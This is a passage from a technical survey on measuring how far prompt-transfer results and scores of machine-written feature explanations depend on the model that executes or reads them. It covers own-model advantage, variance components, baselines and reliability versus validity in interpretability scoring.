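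Descriptions average 64 with the model they were written or tuned for (the diagonal cells) and 58 with the other models, so the difference, δ, is 6. Double-centring gives the same answer, since the diagonal residuals are all +4 and 4 × 3/2 = 6. This difference accounts for 2 × 6² = 72 of the interaction sum of squares of 126, or 57%.

Executor B still scores higher with A's descriptions (67) than with its own (64), because A writes better descriptions. Checking whether each model does best with its own descriptions is therefore a poor way to test for an own-model advantage.

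The standard error of δ is about √(MS/(n − 1)), where MS is the mean square of what remains of the interaction. Here the remaining sum of squares is 54 with 3 degrees of freedom, so MS is 18 and the standard error is 3. An estimate of 6 or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven, so three models are too few to establish even a fairly large advantage.

Leaving out the diagonal and comparing writers only on other models can distort the comparison, because each writer then faces different executors and the writer that is also the strongest executor loses its best column. In the invented matrix, the writers' averages without the diagonal are 59, 58 and 57, although the true difference from one writer to the next is 6 points. Fitting the writer and executor effects to the remaining cells, as restricted maximum likelihood can do, recovers the right differences.

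In a complete square matrix, every writer's average includes the same δ/n, so the comparison between writers is fair. It is unfair if only some of the writers are also executors. In the 2022 study, InstructGPT was the only executor, so the full δ was added to the scores of its instructions but not to those of GPT-3's.

The household-device benchmark from the first section has a complete published matrix, which allows a rough estimate of δ. The matrix covers three writers and two executors, and only GPT-5-mini is both. When GPT-5-mini replaces Gemini-3-Flash as the executor, success rates fall by 44.81 and 45.82 points (45.32 on average) with the other two writers' instructions, but by only 42.46 points with GPT-5-mini's own. The difference gives an estimate of 2.86 points. GPT-5-mini's success rate with its own instructions was only about one point above what the averages predicted, because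 a single own pairing in a 3 × 2 table leaves just a third of its advantage in the residual. An advantage of nearly 3 points would be large for an executor that succeeds only 12.6% of the time, but with two other writers to compare against, chance alone would produce a gap this big about one time in five.

### Phrasing, tuning and luck

A positive δ can have three causes. First, a model may phrase descriptions in a way that it follows particularly well. Second, someone may have tuned the description to one executor by picking or revising it according to how well that executor does with it, as Zhou and colleagues did in their search. Third, if the winner is the candidate with the highest score on a limited set of items, some of that score is luck, which raises the diagonal unless the final test uses new items.

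We can work out how much of a selected description's lead comes from each source. Suppose we score k candidates on one executor and keep the best. The variance of the selection scores is σ²_y = σ²_D + σ²_DE + σ²_N, where σ²_N is the noise from items and runs. If the effects are normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is c · σ_y, where c is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws (about 2.25 for 50 candidates). The lead divides in proportion to the variances:

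- c · σ²_D/σ_y comes from the description's general quality, and other executors will benefit from it too.
- c · σ²_DE/σ_y comes from the pairing and exists only with this executor.
- c · σ²_N/σ_y is luck and disappears with new items and new runs.

The dependence ratio is therefore also the share of the real gain from selection that is lost when a different executor uses the description.

The next table applies this to two invented sets of 50 candidates, both with a noise variance of 10. The mixed set has a σ²_D of 58 and a σ²_DE of 4. The other set contains only paraphrases of a correct instruction and has a σ²_D of 4 and a σ²_DE of 16.

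| Candidates | Lead in the selection score | Same executor, new items | Other executors, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 19.1 | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| Paraphrases | 12.3 | 8.2 | 1.6 |

In the mixed set, selection mostly removes bad descriptions, which helps every executor. Paraphrases differ little in general quality, so most of the real gain from selecting among them is specific to the executor used for selection. Whether optimized prompts transfer to other executors can therefore depend on the candidate set, even when the search method is the same.

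If we select paraphrases by their scores on four executors instead of one, with the same 100 items each, the expected gain with new executors rises from 1.6 to 2.6 points, because averaging cuts the variance from the interaction and from some of the noise to a quarter.

Selection can also fit a description to test conditions other than the model, such as whether the prompt includes worked examples. Zhou and colleagues chose instructions by their accuracy without examples and then placed them in front of worked examples. On three of the 24 tasks, the instruction and examples together did worse than the instruction alone. They suspected that the instructions were overfit to prompts without examples, so they selected again with the examples in place. This gave equal or slightly better results on every task except rhyming.

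A clean experiment would separately vary the model that writes the candidate descriptions, the model used to select among them and the model that executes the winner. Four models in each role would give 64 combinations per task. If phrasing matters, descriptions would score higher when the executor also wrote them. If tuning matters, they would score higher when the executor was also the model used for selection. Testing on new items would keep lucky selections from inflating the scores. The transfer experiments of 2026 each cover only part of this design.

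### One writer, several tuned prompts

*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* comes closest to isolating the effect of tuning. The experiment used two small Qwen3 models and two small Gemma 4 models, all of which can answer with or without reasoning first. The researchers collected the problems on which reasoning changed a model's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed why each answer changed, and GPT-5.4 turned the diagnoses into three candidate prompts of general advice, such as checking the types of the inputs before tracing a program. The researchers kept the candidate that worked best with that model on a validation set, then tested it on all four models, without reasoning, using problems that had not been used to write or choose it.

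The gains below are in percentage points over each model's score with the original prompt. The last column is a new calculation, and it equals δ because the same original-prompt score is subtracted from every gain in a model's column and cancels out.

| Task | Model's own prompt | Another model's prompt | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which error a program raises | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Writing programs | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
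| Finding an input that produces a given output | 3.5 | −0.7 | 4.2 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| All evaluations | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

A model's "own" prompt here is one built from that model's mistakes and chosen by testing candidates on that model. The 2.2-point difference must come from this tuning, because GPT-5.4 wrote all the prompts, which rules out a model understanding its own phrasing, and the test problems were new, which rules out lucky selection. Diagnosing the model's mistakes probably contributed more than choosing between only three candidates. Each model answered each problem once, with some randomness, so the differences for single tasks are less certain than the overall figure.

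About three-quarters of the gain carried over to other models in error prediction and program writing, but none did in the other two tasks. The researchers suggest that definite checks, such as whether two types are compatible, are easier to reuse than advice that describes one model's strategy. This is plausible, though they didn't test it by varying the advice.

Which model wrote the prompts mattered more than which model's mistakes they were based on. In a further test on two of the tasks, the researchers used one of the small models, instead of the two GPT models, to diagnose the mistakes and write the advice. Accuracy fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points in error prediction and by 3.8 to 11.4 points in finding inputs, depending on which small model was used. These averages include cases where a model advised itself, so any benefit from familiar phrasing was too small to make up for the weaker writing.

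In the same study, borrowed prompts corrected 47.3% of the errors that only the receiving model had made, compared with 21.3% of those that both models had made. This could mean that a prompt transfers abilities from its source model. But problems that only one model gets wrong are also easier on average, and the receiving model would have solved some of them on a second try with its old prompt. In output prediction, borrowed prompts corrected 48.6% of the errors that only the receiving model had made, yet average accuracy fell slightly, so there must have been about as many new errors as corrections.

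### When borrowed prompts help

Two larger transfer experiments seem to disagree. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tuned a system prompt for each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, then ran every prompt on every model. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. They tuned the prompts with GEPA, in which a language model reads an executor's errors and revises the prompt. On 400 new items, a prompt tuned for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average.

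Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles. They took the best prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the other models, which gave 49 pairs. Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

The experiments probably disagree partly because they started from different prompts. The chess experiment started from a single sentence asking for the best move, so almost any sensible advice could help. The other started from a prompt that already explained the task and the permitted answers. A gain over the starting prompt depends on how good that prompt was, whereas δ does not. An average change of −1.4 points therefore doesn't show that the prompts suited their own models particularly well, because they may have gained little on those models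 too.

Chlenski and colleagues also stress that their matrix is asymmetric: giving model A's prompt to model B has a different effect from giving B's prompt to A. This isn't evidence of a pairing effect, because the two cells would differ even if scores were the sum of a prompt effect and an executor effect, as long as one prompt was better or one model responded more to prompts in general. The cells are also noisy. On average, borrowed prompts left 90.4% of a model's answers unchanged. If all the changed answers had switched between right and wrong, the standard error of a typical cell would be about 1.5 points, which is as large as the average effect.

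The most striking chess result is that a prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 improved the scores of all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points. Jev doesn't write text but picks a move from the list of legal ones, and it solved only 7.3% of the puzzles with the starting prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most from Jev's prompt, rising from 14.49% to 17.59%, while the best of the six tuning methods applied to DeepSeek itself averaged 16.28%. Jev's prompt may have helped other models because Jev can't make formatting mistakes, so tuning could not raise its score by fixing them. However, this is only one prompt.

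That prompt accounts for seven of the 31 improvements. The other 42 pairs include 24 improvements and 16 declines. Each source model contributed one prompt, so the 49 pairs cover only seven descriptions, and another run of the same tuning method might have produced a prompt that transferred better or worse.

The selection of prompts also favoured each model's results with its own prompt. Lesort and colleagues chose each model's prompt by its score on the 559 test puzzles, from as many as 18 candidates (six methods with three runs each), and then used the same puzzles for the transfer test. If a prompt happened to suit its own model on those puzzles, repeating the test would not remove that advantage. Other models would benefit only to the extent that the prompt happened to suit the puzzles in general. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because nobody chose Jev's prompt by how well DeepSeek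 did with it. However, the gain is about 17 puzzles and is the largest of the seven for that prompt, so it would probably be somewhat smaller on new puzzles.

The evidence for local gains in the chess study comes mainly from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Its prompt brought the largest improvement on the model it was tuned for but made five of the seven other models worse. Differences in how models respond to worked examples explain this at least as well as an own-model advantage does. The method that worked best for Flash Lite produced prompts consisting mostly of worked examples, and some models do badly with examples even when the examples are their own. One method builds its examples only from puzzles the executor has solved. It raised Flash Lite's accuracy from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. If Luna does worse with Flash Lite's examples, the reason may be that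 it does worse with examples of any kind. This is a real interaction between prompts and executors, but knowing which model the prompt came from wouldn't help to predict it.

### Does similarity between models predict transfer?

So far there is little evidence that a description tuned to one model's habits also suits similar models. In the study of programming advice, the researchers compared how often two models failed on the same problems with how much one gained from the other's prompt. The rank correlation was only 0.10 over 228 evaluations. The two Gemma models failed on many of the same problems, but the smaller one gained 4.2 points with the larger one's prompts, while the larger one lost 2.4 points with the smaller one's.

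That pair also goes against a pattern from earlier work that Lesort and colleagues cite, in which prompts tuned on small models helped larger ones but prompts tuned on large models made smaller ones worse. Jev's prompt fits the pattern, at least in that a weaker model's prompt helped stronger ones. Because there are exceptions in both directions, model size does not reliably predict whether a prompt tuned on one model will help another.

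For each pair of models, Chlenski and colleagues calculated how closely the two agreed on which individual items a new system prompt pushed towards one answer or another. When both models got the same new prompt, the squared correlation between their shifts averaged 0.09. It was between 0 and 0.1 even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose answers under the starting prompt had a squared correlation of 0.84. Two models that give nearly the same answers can therefore react quite differently to the same change of wording. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since most of the shifts were probably small, but it is a good reason not to choose a prompt for one model by testing it on another.

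### What tuning removes

Tuning can make a prompt less portable by removing text that the model it is tuned for doesn't need. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) took a prompt built around a worked example of turning programming requests into logical expressions. They kept cutting pieces from the example as long as a model still gave the same output for two test requests. They did this with six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, at two temperatures, and removed 65% of the characters on average. They then gave each shortened example to all six models.

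At temperature zero, models given another model's shortened examples produced usable answers in 22 of the 30 pairs, with an average accuracy of 78%. Counting the eight failures as zero lowers the average to 57%. Four of the six models scored 100% with their own shortened examples and a fifth scored 90.8%, so δ is between about 25 and 41 points, depending on the sixth model's score.

This is by far the largest own-model advantage in any of these experiments, and the design made it almost inevitable. The researchers kept a cut only if the model they were cutting for still succeeded, without checking the other models, and they tested on the same two requests they had used to make the cuts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model understands its own phrasing, especially since no model wrote any of the text. It does show how much selecting on a single executor can favor that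 executor when nothing in the procedure rewards clarity to other models.

Even so, models did not always do best with the examples shortened for them. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 90.8% with its own but 100% with those shortened for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small. The examples that other models could use also tended to be longer. At temperature zero, those shortened for Gemma 2 kept about 90 tokens, and the other five models averaged 97% with them. Those shortened for Mistral Small kept about 153 tokens, and the other five averaged 89%.

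The source model alone determines little about how well a prompt transfers to other models. At temperature zero, Qwen-2.5-32B's shortened example had about 63 tokens, and no other model could produce a valid answer from it. At temperature 0.5, the same procedure stopped at about 97 tokens, and the other five models averaged 93% with that longer example. If Alfageeh and colleagues had run only the first condition, Qwen-2.5-32B's prompts would have seemed never to transfer. Measuring how well a model's prompts transfer therefore requires several prompts from each model.

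## How far do scores of machine-written explanations depend on the model that reads them?

An explanation of what a model has learned should be true regardless of who reads it, but researchers often score it with a single language model as the reader. If most of the score comes from that reader, or from how that reader and the explanation are paired, the score is weak evidence about the explanation.

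### Explanations of features

Many machine-written explanations describe features. When a language model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild these numbers from a few active units out of many thousands, and each unit is a feature. One feature may be active mainly on feminine pronouns, another on words like "buffer". Nobody decides this in advance, so a language model called the explainer (the writer, in our terms) looks at texts that activate the feature and writes a sentence or two about what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, then tests the explanation in one of three ways:

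- In simulation, the scorer predicts from the explanation how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, the scorer judges which whole texts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation.

Researchers at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 to test explanations of single neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) added detection and fuzzing, which cost at most a fifth as much. The methods can give the same explanation different scores. One feature's explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection, where guessing gives 0.5. The scorer accepted marked words such as "is" as matches but couldn't tell which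 texts with such verbs would activate the feature.

These scores fit into a score matrix with one row per explanation and one column per scorer, but with a complication. All descriptions of the plural task can share the same test words, whereas each feature needs its own test texts. A scorer's difficulties with particular texts therefore no longer cancel when we subtract the column effects, and the expected residual mean square becomes

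E(MS_DE) = σ²_DE + (σ²_EI + σ²_DEI)/n_I + σ²_ε/(n_I · n_R)

The description effect also changes meaning, because σ²_D includes variation in both how good an explanation is and how easy its feature is to explain.

### Varying everything except the scorer

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough reliability study of these scores. They explained features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored the explanations with simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are also the ones that fit the explanation. They then varied one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features. This correlation has the same form as Φ, the dependability coefficient, for a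 single condition. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (the original and three paraphrases) | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |
| Explainer (two models) | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Collection of texts (four) | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
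| Random draw of example texts (five) | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |

Detection scores change little when the explainer changes, while simulation scores depend almost entirely on which example texts were drawn. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the explanations are unlikely to have caused the difference. Fuzzing scores change even when only the wording changes.

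The near-zero values for simulation may understate how consistently it ranks features. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With about 240 features, chance should move such an average by only about 0.02, so something must have changed for all the features at once. Such a shift lowers the intraclass correlation for draws, even though it doesn't change the ranking of features. Removing the shift raises the value for Pythia from −0.02 to about 0.12, according to a new calculation from the published means and standard deviations. That is still so low that ranking features with a coefficient of 0.8 would take nearly thirty draws.

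Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the variance from these choices with that from the autoencoder's design. The design accounted for 0 to 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and measure, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus. They conclude that differences between papers may reflect the scoring procedure rather than the autoencoders.

The conclusion is plausible, but the percentages probably overstate it. Two autoencoders don't have the same features, so a change of design can show up only in the average score, whereas a change of texts also affects the scores of individual features. On Pythia, the choice of text collection accounts for 60% of the variance in detection. Yet the average detection scores in the four collections are all between 0.66 and 0.69, so most of that 60% must come from changes in individual features' scores. Much of this change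 cancels out when the scores are averaged to compare two autoencoders. The percentages also leave out the stable differences between features, so they can't show how large the procedure's effect is compared with what the scores are supposed to measure.

Gemini Flash produced all the scores, so the study can't estimate how much they depend on the scorer (σ²_E) or on its pairing with the explanation (σ²_DE). The stable differences between features include both σ²_DE and the variance due to the explanation itself (σ²_D). If half of the stable variance behind the 0.85 correlation for detection is specific to Gemini, scores from a different scorer reading another explainer's explanations would correlate with Gemini's at only about 0.42. If none of it is specific to Gemini, the correlation would be 0.85. The study's data fit both cases equally well.

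Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases and half of the explanations in the comparison of explainers. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may look more robust to paraphrasing than they are, because the paraphraser and the scorer have the same biases.

### Changing the scorer

Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three scorers. These are the median scores:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
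|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The two larger models differ little in fuzzing and detection, but Claude is better at simulation, the hardest of the three tests. How much the executor matters therefore depends on the scoring method. The row for the small Llama model may contain an error, because its medians and quartiles for fuzzing and detection are identical to those in another table, where the same model wrote the explanations instead of scoring them.

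We can't calculate σ²_DE from this table because medians don't show whether the scorers agree about which explanations are good. One indirect sign suggests they don't fully agree. On 100 explanations, the rank correlation between fuzzing and simulation scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75 when Claude did the simulation instead of Llama 3.1 70B. The two models must have ranked some explanations differently, though this may be because Claude's scores were less noisy.

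*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a more recent comparison, gives a better idea of the size of the interaction. It used GPT-4's published explanations of 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 had averaged 0.160 when simulating the neurons from these explanations. With the same explanations and texts, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.125, and Jev, the model from the chess study that picks among given options, averaged 0.197. Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons.

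The average difference between the scores from Jev and GPT-4 was 0.037, with a published margin of 0.0061. If that margin is a standard error, the difference for a single neuron has a standard deviation of 0.0061 × √400, or about 0.12. That difference contains two residuals, one for each reader, so a typical residual is about 0.12/√2, or 0.09. The three readers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.04, so changing the reader affects the scores of single explanations more than it affects the average.

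Some of the 0.09 must be noise. Little of it comes from variation between Jev's runs, since scoring the same inputs twice gave predictions that correlated above 0.99. But the 0.09 also includes chance differences in how well each reader does on the texts used for a particular neuron. Calculating a dependence ratio would require a second set of texts and the spread of the explanations' average scores.

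The model that reads a description can also be used for tasks other than prediction. *FADE* (2025), a framework for judging feature descriptions, uses GPT-4o-mini as its default evaluator. Its scores varied a lot when it was applied to 1,000 features in each of several models. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the descriptions and to some features being hard to interpret. Because the scores come from one evaluator, some of the variation could also come from how well each description suits GPT-4o-mini.

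One of its measures, clarity, has the evaluator write texts that fit the description and checks whether they activate the feature more than random texts do. The score therefore depends partly on how well the evaluator writes. For purity and two other measures, the evaluator rates how well each text fits the description as 0, 1 or 2, and every text rated 1 is then discarded (*Semantic Regexes*, 2025). An evaluator that often chooses the middle rating is left with fewer and clearer cases, so two evaluators given the same texts may base their scores on different subsets. A fair comparison would use only the texts that neither rated 1.

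### What a reader knows without the explanation

Prior knowledge can also raise a reader's score. In the balanced test by Poché and colleagues, simulators that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the explained model's mistakes, even if it matches every correct prediction. So simulators seem to make some of the same mistakes from prior knowledge alone, perhaps because certain texts mislead most models.

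Poché and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation: lists of concepts the explained model uses, weights showing which words mattered, and reasons written in sentences. They first tried several methods of each kind with Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, then repeated the comparison with three other simulators, using only the best method of each kind. Explanations brought small gains with Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, and the clearest gains came from concepts. These three simulators gave the same prediction in about 85% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. It also agreed less with the explained model, so Poché and colleagues suggest it may have been less capable.

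Three simulators agreed 85% of the time, but most of their predictions stayed the same without the explanation, so much of the agreement probably comes from prior knowledge of the task. The agreement therefore doesn't establish that the simulators use explanations in the same way.

The researchers suspect that simulators solve the task themselves instead of working out how the explained model behaves. In one example, the explained model sorted biographies by profession. One method described its concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another offered "Professor" and "Faculty" as a concept that counted against the class. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the subset of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations helped more on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own knowledge was less useful.

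The simulators may have ignored the explanations, or the explanations may have contained little that a simulator didn't already know. In either case, a small σ²_D in such a test doesn't mean that all the explanations are equally good. The experiments covered only simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning step, so stronger models may behave differently.

### Subtracting a baseline

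Because an executor effect includes what the executor already knows, each executor should also take the test without the description. Let b_e be executor e's score without one. The gain from description d is then

g_de = y_de − b_e

The subtraction lowers every score in a column by the same amount. The differences between descriptions stay the same, and so do the residuals, so σ²_D, σ²_DE and the ranking coefficient Eρ² don't change. Only the executor component does. If B_e is how far executor e's true baseline lies from the average baseline, the new component is

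σ²_E + σ²_B − 2 · cov(E, B) + σ²_N

where σ²_N is the noise in the baseline, assuming that it is independent of the other noise. Leaving the noise aside, subtraction makes executors more alike only if the covariance is more than half of σ²_B. If the baselines are unrelated to how well executors do with a description, subtracting them makes matters worse.

We can try this on Singh and colleagues' mathematics table, which includes each model's accuracy without a prompt. The calculation is new and uses the other three rows.

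| | Description | Executor | Residual | Φ with one executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 102 | 295 | 167 | 0.18 |
| Gain over no prompt | 102 | 153 | 167 | 0.24 |

Subtracting the baseline roughly halves the executor component and changes the order of the executors. GPT-3 has the highest average accuracy with a prompt, but it already got 28.4% right without one. GPT-NeoX got only 8.5% right without a prompt and has the largest average gain. But Φ rises only from 0.18 to 0.24, so a description's gain with one of these models is still a poor predictor of its gain with another.

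For explanations of features or of several different models, a single baseline per executor isn't enough. Each row has its own test cases, and some rows are easier to predict than others without any explanation. We therefore need a baseline b_de for every cell. Subtracting it changes all three components. Writing F_d for how easy row d is without an explanation, relative to the average row, the new description component is

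σ²_D + σ²_F − 2 · cov(D, F)

plus noise. It measures how much the explanations add, without the advantage of describing something predictable. The interaction changes in the same way, because a reader may know a lot about one topic and little about another.

The cost is extra noise in every cell, which matters because the gains are often small. Suppose a reader answers 100 test cases with and without an explanation. The explanation corrects six answers and spoils four, so the gain is 2 points. If f is the share of answers corrected and s the share spoiled, the standard error of the gain is

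√[ (f + s − (f − s)²) / n ]

which is 3.2 points here, more than the gain itself. If the two conditions used separate sets of 100 cases and the reader got about 70% right, it would be about 6.5 points. Even with the same cases, bringing the standard error down to half a point would take about 4,000 of them.

Subtraction doesn't solve the ceiling problem either. A reader that gets 95% right without an explanation can gain at most 5 points, while one that gets 50% right can gain 50. Dividing the gain by the room left for improvement, which some researchers might prefer, also changes the interaction and multiplies the noise by 20 for the first reader but only 2 for the second. Choosing harder cases seems better, and Poché and colleagues recommend tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it learned in training.

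Swapping an explanation for that of another feature is a good alternative to leaving it out, because the prompt keeps the same format. Chen did this with 49 features of GPT-2 small. Jev's average simulation score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. The gap between the two readers is about 0.14 both before and after subtracting the scores with swapped explanations. Prior knowledge therefore explains almost none of the gap, and Jev probably made better use of the explanations.

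### Rules that never use the explanation

Test items can give away the answer even to a reader with no knowledge of the topic. Chen found this in stored fuzzing results for 500 random features on Neuronpedia, a website that collects explanations of features. The texts that activated a feature were usually 17 tokens long, cut so that the most active token was in the middle. In the texts that didn't activate it, the middle token was rarely marked. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on activating and non-activating texts) of 0.979. The language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838.

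Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code. If the marks in the non-activating texts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the language models' scores. A second rule used only the number of marked tokens, so it didn't depend on their reconstructed positions, and it scored 0.969.

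OpenAI's data for simulation had a different flaw. The five texts on which a neuron was most active came first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five scored 0.227, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, so its score is somewhat inflated. GPT-4 couldn't have used the rule because it didn't see the order of the texts.

The scorers in the fuzzing runs showed little sign of using the middle token. In a smaller sample, three language models each saw 11 activating texts in which that token wasn't marked. The middle-token rule gets all 11 wrong, while the models got 9 or 10 right. But a scorer can learn such a shortcut. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's texts to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features, while the same kind of model trained without explanations scored 0.438. We would learn very little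 about the explanations by using this model as a scorer.

To see whether the flaw changes which features look well explained, Chen had Jev score 49 features on Neuronpedia's texts and on new texts cut at random positions. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, though the new texts were also longer. The two rankings of the features had a correlation of 0.73. Chen's planned test didn't show that the flaw reorders features, but with only one scorer and 49 features, it could have missed a partial reordering.

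A flaw like this can go unnoticed in any component of a score matrix. If all the scorers use the shortcut equally, it raises the grand mean. If only some do, it adds to the executor effect, and if it works better for some features than for others, it adds to σ²_D. Chen recommends reporting the best rule that ignores the explanation alongside every score, which requires no extra model calls.

### High reliability without validity

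A score is reliable if it stays much the same when the readers or test items change. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, here what an explanation reveals about the model. The variance components can establish only reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues say explicitly that they studied reliability, which they regard as a precondition for validity.

An explanation can score well without describing how the model makes its decisions. Researchers can replace class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop simulators from solving the task themselves, so that the simulator has to learn what each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that names the class as its own concept. For a model that sorts biographies by profession, it links "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". From this, the simulator can learn what the label means but not how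 the model recognizes surgeons. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, the empty explanation scored higher than every real method of finding concepts.

Other capable simulators would probably benefit from leaked class names too, since matching "surgeon" with a surgeon's biography takes little skill. The empty explanation would then have a large description effect and a small interaction, and testing it with many more simulators would only make its lead look more secure. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't be enough, because synonyms can also reveal the labels. Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation in every such test, so researchers can see how much a method could score by leaking labels.

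To see how this affects the numbers, suppose that an explanation's general effect is the sum of two independent parts,

D_d = T_d + L_d

where T_d is what it reveals about the model and L_d is what it leaks about the test. Let their variances be 20 and 80, and let σ²_DE be 10. With one reader and no noise, Eρ² is 100/110, or 0.91, which looks excellent. But the correlation between the scores and T_d is only √(20/110), or 0.43. With an unlimited number of readers, Eρ² would reach 1 and the correlation would rise only to 0.45.

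Checking validity therefore takes evidence from outside the score matrix. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted texts that activated the features. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is encouraging, but people can find an explanation convincing when it fits the texts in front of them and misses what else activates the feature. In one of their examples, an explanation based on a feature's most strongly activating texts described buffers that separate or protect things. The feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. An explanation that covered these uses scored 0.93 in detection, and the narrower one scored 0.74. A test limited to the most strongly activating texts could easily have missed this difference.
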